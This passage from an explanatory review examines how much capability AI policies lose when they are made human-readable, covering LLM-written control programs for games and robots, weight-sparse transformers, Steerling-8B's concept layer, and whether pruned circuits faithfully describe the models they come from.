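The third row is the main comparison, and even there, whether the programs do better or worse than PPO depends on which version of PPO is the reference. The programs learned faster at first. After a million steps, those that read images had a median of 0.32, clearly above PPO, but PPO had overtaken them by 10 million steps.

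Selection makes the code look better in the last two rows. The code's results were selected from two kinds of input, while PPO's were not, and choosing the best single run for each game raises the code's median from 0.83 to 1.18. The second row compares the two methods more fairly.

The step counts also leave out the computation the agent's large language model uses to read logs, write code and inspect videos, and Weng does not measure it in the same units as PPO's training. Guo and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments, where calls to the model were the main expense, while PPO's million steps ran cheaply on a local machine. Code would have the advantage if each step of play were expensive, as it is with a physical robot.

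PPO after 10 million steps is also far from the best neural network results on Atari. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, plans with a learned model of each game and reached a median human-normalised score of about 20. Relative to MuZero, the code's median of 0.83 is a capability cost of about 96%. CleanRL's PPO, which is also a neural network, would have a capability cost of about 95%, so most of the difference probably comes from the amount of training and the learning method. MuZero learned from around 20 billion frames of play, while Weng's agents were limited to 20 million. Still, nobody has shown that readable programs can reach MuZero's scores across the 57 games, so the small capability costs in the table apply only to a modest reference.

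The medians also obscure large losses on particular games. PPO remained far ahead on Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. The programs did relatively well on others, including Asterix, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. INTERPRETER's trees had failed on Tennis.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb around a room full of hazards and fetch a key before earning any points. In an earlier attempt, Weng's agent searched through possible sequences of moves and got closer to the key but never scored. One of the 342 later runs earned 400 points in 1,769 steps. Its program was essentially a fixed list of 86 moves, each a short series of button presses.

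The list is easy to read, but it is hardly a policy in the sense used here, because the actions do not depend on what the program observes. An auditor would learn that the sequence works from one starting position, but not what happens if a hazard arrives a moment late. Weng's settings also made such a list more likely to succeed, because they switched off an option that repeats the previous button press at random. Researchers often use this option in Atari games, and it defeats memorised sequences.

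Weng concludes that some games need more than a set of if-then rules. The program would have to combine short routines, recover when one of them fails, and remember what it has already tried. Code can express all of this, so the failure does not prove a representation gap. But an agent that edits a policy after watching it fail learns little from a game in which every early attempt scores zero.

### Robots that plan with a simulator

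Ant is a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. Weng's agent first wrote a rhythmic gait in which each joint follows a wave and the left and right legs move in opposite phase. This earned 2,291 points. Steering corrections and more complicated waves raised the score to 3,162, after which tuning stopped helping.

The agent then added a planner. Before each move, the program tries dozens of small variations on the gait in a copy of the simulator, looking several steps ahead. It makes the first move of the best variation, then plans again. The score rose to 6,146 in the best episode and averaged 6,006 over five. A similar program for HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, averaged 11,836.7 over five episodes, with a lowest score of 11,735.

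Weng says both results are in the range of common deep reinforcement learning results but does not name a specific reference, so a capability cost cannot be calculated from them. The HalfCheetah score is well above the 8,898 points of the network that Ringer and Tokic distilled, but the program has an advantage in that comparison because, unlike the network, it uses an exact model of the physics before every move. A real robot's controller would have only an approximate model.

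Planning also makes the policy harder to audit. A person can read how the program scores a possible future and check whether that score leaves out something important, such as a penalty for falling. But the program's simulatability is poor even though its source code is short. Nobody could work out the next move by hand, because this would mean simulating dozens of short futures.

Ahmed and colleagues built policies as programs that need no simulator at run time. For each robot, a language model wrote 14 short formulas, such as the tilt of the body, the forward speed or a wave that depends on time. An automatic search then fitted a weight for each formula at each joint. The HalfCheetah policy is thus six weighted sums, one per joint, with 84 weights in all.

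The paper reports that these programs beat several alternatives, but those alternatives were weak. They were methods that plan with a learned model written as code, and a neural method trained on a fixed set of recorded data, which scored −1.3 on HalfCheetah. The networks and trees from Ringer and Tokic's study are stronger baselines. The performance losses below are calculated with random play set to zero, and are approximate because the two studies may have used different versions of the robots.

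| Robot | 14-formula program | Distilled tree | Neural network | Cost of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 321 | 355 | 355 | 10% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 5,023 | 8,898 | 56% |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 1,815 | 3,917 | 65% |

The programs are much smaller than the trees, which could have up to 1,024 leaves. The Walker2d program walks worse than its return suggests. It moved 3.1 metres in 1,000 steps and earned most of its return by staying upright. Weng's HalfCheetah program scored higher than the network by planning with the simulator. Readable programs that react quickly, without planning in a simulator, have so far been poor substitutes for a network on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

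### Comparisons with matched budgets

Ahmed and colleagues also compared programs with PPO on six Atari games. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and allowed 20 calls per run. The programs outscored PPO on all six games when PPO had trained for 100,000 steps. After 20 million steps, PPO was ahead on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but still behind on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby.

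The winning Pong program is a few lines long. An earlier version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, always arrived late, and lost by eight points. The model changed the target to the ball's predicted height five steps later and halved the paddle's margin of error. The revised program won the next game by 18 points. The best possible result is a 21-point win, so requiring an auditable policy lowers the Pong score by at most 3 points, or about 7% of the 42-point range between the worst and best results.

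These controllers also coped with some changes to the game. In Flappy Bird, where the player keeps a bird in the air between pipes, programs written for the normal game kept working unmodified under stronger gravity, added drag and narrower gaps. When a program did fail, refitting its numbers was often enough, but not when gravity pointed upwards, because that requires a different rule. An auditor who had approved the original program could check a refitted one by looking only at the numbers that changed.

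The programs from MLES performed about as well as PPO when both had the same number of attempts. On new car-racing tracks, the programs scored 96.4 and PPO 94.5. On new landings in LunarLander, the programs scored 0.82 and PPO 0.85, where 1 or more means a successful landing every time. The search started from a simple existing program, which considerably helped GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two language models. Without that starting program, programs written by GPT-4o-mini scored 92.0 on the training tracks, and those written by the newer GPT-5-mini scored 100.

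Guo and colleagues obtained a 59-line program for LunarLander with 200 calls to GPT-4o. It uses different rules for high, middle and low altitudes, and mostly decides when to brake and how to correct a tilt. The capability cost depends entirely on the measure:

| Measure | Random | Program | PPO | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −200 | 144 | 214 | 17% |
| Landings that count as successful | 0% | 70% | 60% | −17% |

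A landing counted as successful if it earned at least 200 points. If 70% of the program's landings succeeded and the overall average was 144, the other 30% must have averaged about 12 points or less. The program therefore succeeds more often than PPO but scores badly when it fails. PPO ran with default settings for only a million steps, so a better-tuned network might beat the program on both success rate and average score. Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree averaged 233 on this task, which suggests that the program's shortfall is at least partly a search gap.

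The widest comparison with a matched budget comes from fluid dynamics, where a controller might use small jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) tested coding agents on 13 flow-control problems in one, two and three dimensions. It barred the agents from writing neural networks and from reading hidden variables in the simulator. With the same simulation budget, the agents' programs matched or beat the best available neural policy on 10 of the 13 problems. Each simulation takes a lot of computation, so a method that improves after a few tests has an advantage over one that needs millions of steps.

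### Games against opponents

When a game has several players, the best policy depends on what the others do. A standard approach keeps a pool of policies, finds the mixture that is hardest to beat, and trains a neural network to beat it. The network then joins the pool and the process repeats. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the network with a program. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the program, given either the opponents' source code or a description of it.

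One test was a 1,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors against each of 43 programs from old competitions. A random player breaks even on average, but a good player exploits patterns in its opponent's moves. The table shows wins minus losses per match.

| Player | Average result |
|---|---|
| Networks from the standard approach | −109 |
| Programs, refined after each test | 160 |
| Language model with 27 billion parameters, predicting every move | 193 |
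| Language model with 70 billion parameters, predicting every move | 201 |

The networks did worse than random play, so they are useless as a reference. The programs have a capability cost of 20% relative to the larger language model, but they take far less compute to run because the language model has to make a prediction in every round.

The best single program scored 238, more than either language model, though it was again selected as the best of many attempts. It runs 32 predictors at once and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent success. It also guesses how the opponent is predicting its moves. The code has clear comments and each predictor is simple, but the next move depends on all of them together, so a person may not be able to review the program even though its code is visible.

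Hennes and colleagues also tested a six-card version of poker. Over 100 hands, the best programs won an average of 49 points against three opponents, compared with 13 for the networks and 40 for a near-perfect strategy computed by a non-neural algorithm. The programs lost only about four points when they played against that strategy. But the other two opponents always called or always folded, and nobody trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in the programs. The researchers leave open whether the method would work in games such as StarCraft, where a player observes far more than fits easily into a prompt.

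Human-written programs are a useful reference for agent-written ones because both have the same form. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) entered coding agents in 12 games from a student programming competition, against 1,920 archived human entries. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, finished first in six games. No agent finished first in the other six, most of which have longer rules. Humans wrote better programs for those six games, so the agents' shortfall there is a search gap, meaning they failed to find programs that were possible to write.

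### The limit at perception

Nearly all of these programs start from numbers with a clear meaning. The LunarLander program receives the craft's height and speed. The Atari programs of Ahmed and colleagues, whose method does not work from pixels, receive a list of objects that other software has extracted from the screen.

Simple image processing can sometimes extract the information a program needs. Weng's Breakout program finds the ball by its colour, and the MLES car-racing programs read the track from the image. Weng also tried two tasks in VizDoom, a first-person shooting game, the simpler of which requires the player to pick up a medical kit at the right moment. On that task, a program that received the positions of objects scored about 1.01, while one that used only the screen and the player's health averaged 0.94 over ten games, with a low of 0.29. Game graphics are simple and consistent,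 and Weng cannot imagine an agent writing a program without a neural network that solves ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs.

Robots that handle everyday objects need that ability, so their programs call neural networks. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, tested 12 language models on writing programs for robot arms. The programs can call SAM 3, a network that outlines whatever object a phrase describes, and Molmo 2, which points to it. A program to pick up a cube looks roughly like this:

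```
outline  = find("red cube", camera image)      neural network
position = centre of outline, from depth       geometry
if position is within reach:                   readable rule
    move above it, lower the arm, close the gripper
```

Only the part of the policy outside the network is auditable. An auditor could prove that the gripper never closes unless the network's output indicates a red cube within reach. But the auditor could not prove from the program alone that the gripper never closes on someone's hand, because that requires knowing that the network never mistakes a hand for a cube.

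Extra checks in the readable part help less than they seem to. Suppose the network is wrong in 1% of images, and the program waits for three detections in a row. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But three images taken a moment apart show the same scene in the same light, so whatever caused one error will probably cause another, and the rate at which all three are wrong could be close to 1%.

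The capability lost with such a program therefore comes only from making its decisions readable. Requiring the vision to be readable too would reduce capability much more, and might remove most of the system's ability on ordinary photographs.

Fu and colleagues compared language models with two references, one of which was a set of programs written by seven of the researchers, who could test and debug their work. These programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials on seven tasks. No language model matched this rate when it had one attempt and only basic functions to call. The models did better when they could call higher-level functions written by people, such as one that handles a whole grasp, so part of the success in earlier work is due to the people who designed those functions.

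The second reference was a group of neural policies that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The strongest, π0.5, and CaP-Agent0, a system that writes code, were tested on 30 tasks with changes that the neural policies had not been trained on. When objects had swapped places, π0.5 succeeded in 25% of trials on average and CaP-Agent0 in 20%, a capability cost of 20%. When the instruction named a different object, π0.5 succeeded in less than 1% and CaP-Agent0 in 16%. Both systems failed most of the time, so neither result is much evidence about robots that are good enough to use.

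CaP-Agent0 is also not an auditable policy. While the robot is working, its language models write each new piece of code based on the result of the previous one. An auditor could read the code afterwards, but could not know in advance what the system would write.

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the program before the test. Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs for a real two-armed robot, and could try ideas in simulation or ask a person to guide the arms through a task. The finished programs ran without the language model, but still relied on the robot's perception software. They succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%) on eight tasks that included packing shoes and plugging in a charger. No neural policy was tested on the same tasks, so the capability cost is unknown.

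One program in the same study, which the agent had refined in a simulator, failed to pick up the charger's plug in every trial on the real robot. It probably failed because the real depth camera has blind spots at close range that the simulated camera did not reproduce. Someone reading the program could have followed every step of the grasp without noticing a mistake, unless they also knew about the blind spots.

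## Language models built to be readable

Language models wrote many of the programs in the previous section, but their own policies are opaque. A language model's policy maps the text so far to the next piece of text, and nobody knows how to write that mapping as a short program. Researchers have instead tried to train neural networks that are easier to read. OpenAI's method forces nearly all of a network's weights to zero and needs 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, adds a layer of named concepts and reports a small penalty that does not grow with scale. The two methods make different parts of a model readable, so these results need not conflict.

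### Training with almost every weight at zero

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each position in the list is called a channel. The network's layers read from the channels and add their results back. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layers between them consist of neurons, each of which computes one number from a single token's channels. At the end, the last token's channels determine a score for every possible next token.

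In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron reads every channel. The network can therefore spread one idea over many neurons and use each neuron for several unrelated ideas. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and limited how many connections they could have. Each training step went like this:

1. Calculate an ordinary update and apply it to all the weights.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest weights, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.

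A weight at zero can become nonzero again, because the next update also applies to it and may make it large enough to keep. The share of weights kept starts at 100% and falls gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron then has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in a dense network.

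One component stays dense, a table that records how strongly each token predicts each possible next token. The table has about four million entries, but each has a simple meaning, and the sparse layers don't need to memorise common token pairs that the table already covers.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Even a sparse network has too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of it, which they call a circuit, that could perform a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they gave every node in the network a switch that, when off, fixes the node at its average value over the training text. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads or writes a channel. An algorithm then adjusted the switches, but not the weights, to leave as few nodes on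 as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15 on the task. At that loss, the right token typically gets a probability of about 86%.

One task is to close a string in Python. A string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works roughly like this:

```
detector = positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind
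type     = positive at a double mark, negative at a single one
copied   = type, read from the token where detector is high
if copied > 0:  close with a double mark
otherwise:      close with a single mark
```

Two neurons near the start of the network compute the detector and the type. Much later, an attention layer uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit still performs the task when every other node is switched off, and the rest of the network does badly when only the circuit is switched off.

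Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure. When a list ends, the model has to choose between one closing bracket and two, depending on whether the list is inside another. One attention layer averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later one checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so two open brackets give 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with the whole network running. Similarly capable dense models failed in the same way. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment also made the sparse model choose the wrong ending, as the circuit suggested it would.

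The bracket circuit is much less isolated than the one for quotation marks. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while the bracket circuit's six main channels have 283, and the parts the researchers left out of their simplified description have another 1,217. They think the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without a known task as a guide. An auditor could therefore check how a model performs a behaviour that someone has already thought of, but would have more trouble finding one that nobody was looking for.

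### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that had about the same loss on ordinary text. The sparse model's circuits were on average roughly 16 times smaller across the tasks.

Zeroing more of the weights in a network of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both, because the same number of connections can be placed in more positions and each neuron ends up with fewer of them. Scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable was difficult. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

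The compute multiplier of 100 to 1,000 is partly due to hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other arithmetic. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix do not form dense blocks. If the software treats the matrix as dense anyway, and 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are by zero. Training also has to calculate updates for the zero weights, since some of them may need to become nonzero again.

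Another part of the multiplier comes from how the models are trained. Many neurons stop responding to anything during training, and Gao and colleagues believe their method searches inefficiently through the possible sets of connections. Better algorithms could reduce this part but could not remove the hardware penalty, because a chip that sends each weight to its own destination needs space for the wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic. The researchers think it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way, since even a hundredfold increase would make such a training run impractical.

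Gao and colleagues hope instead to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look for the same mechanisms in dense models. They have also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with translations between the two networks' internal values. When they changed the "quotation type" value in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the wrong quotation mark. This approach avoids the drawbacks of running a sparse model, but the sparse model is then only an explanation of the policy in use, so Rudin's objection to such explanations applies.

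### When a circuit misdescribes the model

A circuit is useful to an auditor only if it is faithful, meaning that the full model works the same way. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and some did on the third, but the circuits were often unfaithful.

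Drori first asked for a circuit that performs an absurd task: after a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", it had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible task of predicting "she" or "he" took about 10 nodes.

Pruning can create a behaviour that the full model doesn't have, even though all the weights in the resulting circuit come from that model. Suppose four nodes add +3, +2, −4 and −1 to the score for "is". In the full model they cancel out, so it has no preference for "is". If pruning switches off the last two, the remaining nodes add 5 and the pruned model strongly prefers "is".

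Other tests found the same problem in circuits for sensible tasks. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. In another case, the full model attended to an earlier name to choose a pronoun, while the circuit attended equally to every earlier token and got the right answer in another way.

The most worrying result for an auditor is that a pruned circuit can fail on inputs that the full model usually handles correctly. Drori studied sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, and many of these produced circuits that used only this wrong rule. Those circuits failed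 when both names had the same gender, although the full model still gave the right pronoun 81% of the time. Someone who read one of these circuits would have wrongly predicted that the model would fail too. The opposite mistake, in which the circuit looks safe but the model is not, seems equally possible.

Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training is a dead end. The replication also set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas the original set them to their average values. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the irrelevant nodes take values from other, randomly chosen texts.

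Replies to Drori's post mostly accepted the evidence. One commenter found the changed roles of nodes convincing but had usually seen averages produce the smaller circuits. Another argued that a large enough heap of random metal will contain a usable screw, but that this does not prove people can learn nothing about a screw's purpose from its shape. The existence of spurious circuits does not make every circuit spurious, but an auditor still needs a way to distinguish spurious circuits from genuine ones.

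A third commenter, who had seen the same problem in related work, proposed an adversarial test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an opponent then switches off any combination of the others to make the circuit fail. In the four-node example, the opponent would leave the −4 and −1 nodes on, and the preference for "is" would disappear. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built a test of this kind into a method for dense models. The method splits a trained model's weights into simple parts, of which only a few should matter for any given input, and requires the output to hold even when the others are removed in the most damaging way. Applying it to a model with 67 million parameters let them edit how that model predicts emoticons. The method does not reduce the model's capability, because it explains the original model after training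 and leaves it in use.

The 16-fold difference is therefore between circuits that can perform a task, which may not be the mechanisms the models use. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a pruning method that passes a better test of faithfulness.

### Reading one weight at a time

Another way to avoid misleading circuits is to skip pruning and ask what a single weight does across all kinds of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this for weights in the neuron layers of four models. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the best rule was that it matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

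For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applies must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else must recover at most 25%. The rule also cannot apply to more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would recover all the lost performance without showing where the weight matters. The table shows how many nonzero weights passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

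| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes individual weights easier to describe. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable rule, and even among those with a large effect on predictions, only about a quarter have one. Counting the zero weights as understood would bring the share understood in OpenAI's model above 99%, but those weights don't affect the model's output, and an auditor needs to understand the ones that do.

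The method probably misses some weights that a person could describe. Its rules use only nearby tokens, so they cannot express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Using stronger language models to find rules also raised the share of weights with passing rules by up to about 30 percentage points. However, a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. For a neuron that responds to numbers, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate rules for several of its nine incoming weights, such as one for single digits and another for three-digit numbers. A reader would still need to work out how the neuron combines them and what later layers do with the result.

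### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs took a different approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which it described in August 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, left most of the network dense and changed its last step. An ordinary transformer ends with a vector *h*, the final channel values for a token, and multiplies it by a table of weights to score each possible output. Steerling first splits *h* into three parts:

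```
h = (k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …) + (u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …) + ε
     named concepts      unnamed concepts    remainder
```

Each k is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a named concept is present, and each K is a vector the model learned for that concept. The u's and U's work the same way for a much larger set of unnamed concepts. The remainder ε is the part of *h* left over after both sets of concepts are accounted for.

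Each final score is a sum, so an engineer can read off each part's exact contribution. Suppose the token "goal" gets a score of 6.0. The concept "football" might supply 2.5 of this, other named concepts 0.5, unnamed concepts 2.0 and the remainder 1.0. An engineer who sets "football" to zero at this step knows in advance that the score will fall to 3.5. Guide Labs uses such edits to steer the model towards or away from a topic.

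The named concepts come from the training data. Guide Labs had a language model attach about 500 million short tags to passages from 6.6 million documents, then grouped the tags into roughly 33,000 concepts, such as areas of mathematics or medicine. A smaller model learned to apply these concept labels to all 1.5 trillion tokens of training data.

Each label covers a passage and does not specify which tokens express the concept. During training, the model therefore combines the concept strengths it predicts for individual tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage. If a passage has three tokens with strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the combined probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 1) = 0.6. If the passage has the label, training pushes this probability towards 1.

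Other parts of the training make the model less likely to bypass the named concepts. The training algorithm removes the remainder at random so that the model cannot rely on it too heavily, and it penalises unnamed concepts that duplicate named ones. Early in training, it also feeds the correct labels into the final step instead of the model's own predictions, which are still unreliable.

Guide Labs checked the names in a study where nine people saw lists of words unusually common in passages with a given label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. In a second round covering 34 concepts, people rated how well names fit without knowing where the names came from. Machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants scored 3.50. The names therefore describe the labelled text reasonably well, but the study did not test whether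 the model's internal vector for a concept carries only the meaning in its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender, which an auditor who read only the name would miss.

### The scaling experiment

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept layer reduces performance by training four families of models over a thousandfold range of compute. Two families predict the next token, one with the concept layer and one without. The other two fill in hidden tokens within a block of text, as Steerling does, also with and without the layer. At each level of compute, they trained models of several sizes to find the best one, then fitted curves to the results.

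They report that the concept layer reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. The larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. These results are the best evidence that the loss is small, because the models in each comparison share the same basic design.

The word "fixed" could mislead, because Madsen and colleagues describe a shift in the exponents of their curves. If these exponents govern loss, as b does in the scaling law given earlier, a constant shift does not produce a constant difference in performance. With a shift of 0.005, the ratio between the two models' losses above the floor would change by about 3.5% with each thousandfold increase in compute. The performance gap could grow or shrink, depending on the direction of the shift.

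If the capability loss shrinks as models grow, that could also be because the concept library stays the same size. The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters and would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's if it kept the same form, so a list of 33,000 concepts burdens a small model more than a large one. But a more capable model presumably uses more ideas, and if the list had to grow to cover them, the burden might not shrink.

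The curves fitted to small models predicted Steerling's loss to within 0.11. That is a good forecast for a much larger model, but it is too imprecise to show that the layer reduces performance only slightly at that size. In the earlier hypothetical example explaining compute multipliers, a loss difference of only 0.06 corresponded to almost ten times the compute.

The main evidence for the full-sized Steerling model is a comparison with other open models of similar size. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of theirs, although they were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The loss in capability could be larger than 10%, because that figure doesn't account for the score a model would get by guessing. For example, if the other models average 60% and guessing gives 25%, they score 35 points above guessing. A model that scores 54% loses 6 of those 35 points, or about 17%.

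More importantly, this comparison does not isolate the effect of readability on capability. Steerling differs from the other models in its training data, compute and method of filling in hidden tokens, as well as in its concept layer. Less compute would make the capability lost to readability look larger than it is, while better data would make it look smaller. Patel and Han's estimates of the gains from better data suggest that the distortion from data could be large. Comparing Steerling with an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way but without the concept layer would show the layer's effect on capability.

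### Why one cost is huge and the other small

The concept layer reduces capability only slightly, mainly because it restricts the model very little. The remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts add up to the original vector *h* unless training has deliberately removed or replaced one of them. Information the named concepts cannot express can still reach the output through the unnamed concepts or the remainder. A layer that allowed only named concepts through would be more readable but would probably reduce capability much more. Weight sparsity, by contrast, restricts every layer, and the only dense route around the restriction is the table of token pairs.

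| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can read | Each connection in a small circuit | How much each named concept adds to a token's score |
| What stays opaque | Most of the network outside the circuits studied | How the model decides which concepts are present, and the unnamed part of each score |
| Reported cost | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | A small offset in scaling curves |

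Neither model meets the definition of auditable used here, so neither result measures the capability cost of a language model whose complete decision rule a person can read. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of its sparse models remain uninterpreted. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

Suppose a bank used a language model to assess loan applications, and an auditor wanted to know whether applicants' surnames affected the decisions. Steerling might show that a concept such as "financial risk" counted against an applicant, but the dense layers before the concept could have activated it because of the surname. Steerling can also estimate how much each word of the input contributed by comparing it with a kind of blank that the model saw throughout training. This could expose the surname's influence on one application, but it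 would not give the auditor a rule that covers all of them. In a weight-sparse model, the auditor could try to trace every connection from the surname to the decision, but the existing models are small and trained on Python code or simple stories, so they could not assess loan applications.

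## How the cost changes with task complexity

The capability costs so far run from zero on CartPole and Breakout to more than half of the performance on simulated walking robots. It is tempting to conclude that readable policies work on simple tasks and fail on complex ones. But "complex" can mean several things, and they affect the cost differently. Five properties of a task can be considered separately:

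- the number of input variables, such as four in CartPole
- noise, meaning how much results vary when the input and the action are the same
- length, in steps from the first action to the reward
- the need for perception, meaning that the input arrives as pixels or sound instead of named quantities
- whether the task has a short description in the language of the auditable form, such as single-input tests for an ordinary tree or arithmetic and loops for a program

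The last is the hardest to measure, but it probably explains the most.

### Input variables

The largest study of how readability relates to properties of tasks is by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025). They started with neural experts for classic control problems (such as CartPole), simulated robots, and Atari games with object positions as input. They distilled these experts into about 40,000 policies across 15 classes, including linear rules, trees and small neural networks. They judged each policy's readability by its size and speed in plain Python.

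The distilled policies performed nearly as well as the experts on classic control, but fell short on average on the robots and the Atari games. Among the Atari games, some readable policies succeeded at Pong, which has 20 input variables in this version, but none succeeded at Seaquest, which has 180.

The researchers then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from several others, to find out which properties of a task predict how readable a good policy can be. The number of state variables was the best predictor. The capability cost instead measures how well a policy of a fixed size performs. The two are related, since limiting policies to a small size greatly reduces performance on any task that only large policies do well.

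The regression is weak evidence, because 40,000 policies do not make up for a small number of tasks. If someone checks five irrelevant, independent properties against results from a dozen tasks, there is a 23% chance that at least one will correlate with the results at 0.58 or stronger by luck. The properties of real tasks also tend to vary together. Seaquest has more variables than CartPole, but it also has more objects, longer games and several goals at once, so it is hard to tell from the regression which of these matters.

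Counting variables can also overstate a task's difficulty. In INTERPRETER's version of Seaquest, most of the inputs never changed. A tree can ignore irrelevant inputs without using more leaves, so extra inputs do not by themselves widen the representation gap. They do make a good tree harder to find, since 20 inputs give 190 pairs to compare and 180 inputs give 16,110.

The failure on Seaquest could therefore be largely a failure to find good small policies. All 40,000 policies came from imitation, which can miss such policies even when they exist. Training on reward does not reliably find them either. In 2026, Kohler and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually missed the best tree on a four-cell grid, where two leaves are enough.

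### Why the number of states is a poor guide

Another common measure of complexity is the number of states a system can be in. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) looked for small decision trees to control 38 simulated systems, such as communication protocols, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. The user chooses ε, which is how far the tree's expected result may fall below the best possible one. The software leaves out states that the policy never reaches and choices that make no difference, then calculates the tree's exact value to check that it is within ε of the best possible result.

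A tree counted as explainable if it had at most 15 nodes, which allows seven tests and eight leaves. Such trees were enough for 15 of the 38 systems with no loss, for 28 with a permitted loss ε of one in a million, and for 30 with ε at one in a hundred. In a small example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. An exact tree from the previous version of the software had 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduced it to 21, and allowing the chance of success to fall by up to 0.1 percentage points reduced it to five. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down.

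Some of these results are less impressive than they look. For one protocol, the older software produced a tree with 171,373 nodes, while the new software produced a tree with only one node because every possible choice eventually succeeds. That system had many states but posed no real control problem. A fixed ε can also hide a serious loss of safety. If the best policy fails once in a million runs, a tree within 0.01 of it could fail once in a hundred.

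Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, give three reasons why a huge system may need only a small tree: the best policy visits few of the states, many states allow only one action, and in many others a random action is as good as any. They also shrank two large trees by repeatedly replacing branches with smaller ones, which lowered capability by about 1%. The tree for a network protocol with 1.5 million states went from 236 tests to 22, and the tree for a consensus protocol with only 23,000 states went from 841 to 452. The network protocol has 65 times as many states, but its final tree is about a twentieth of the size. Smaller trees may exist, since the search stopped after an hour at most.

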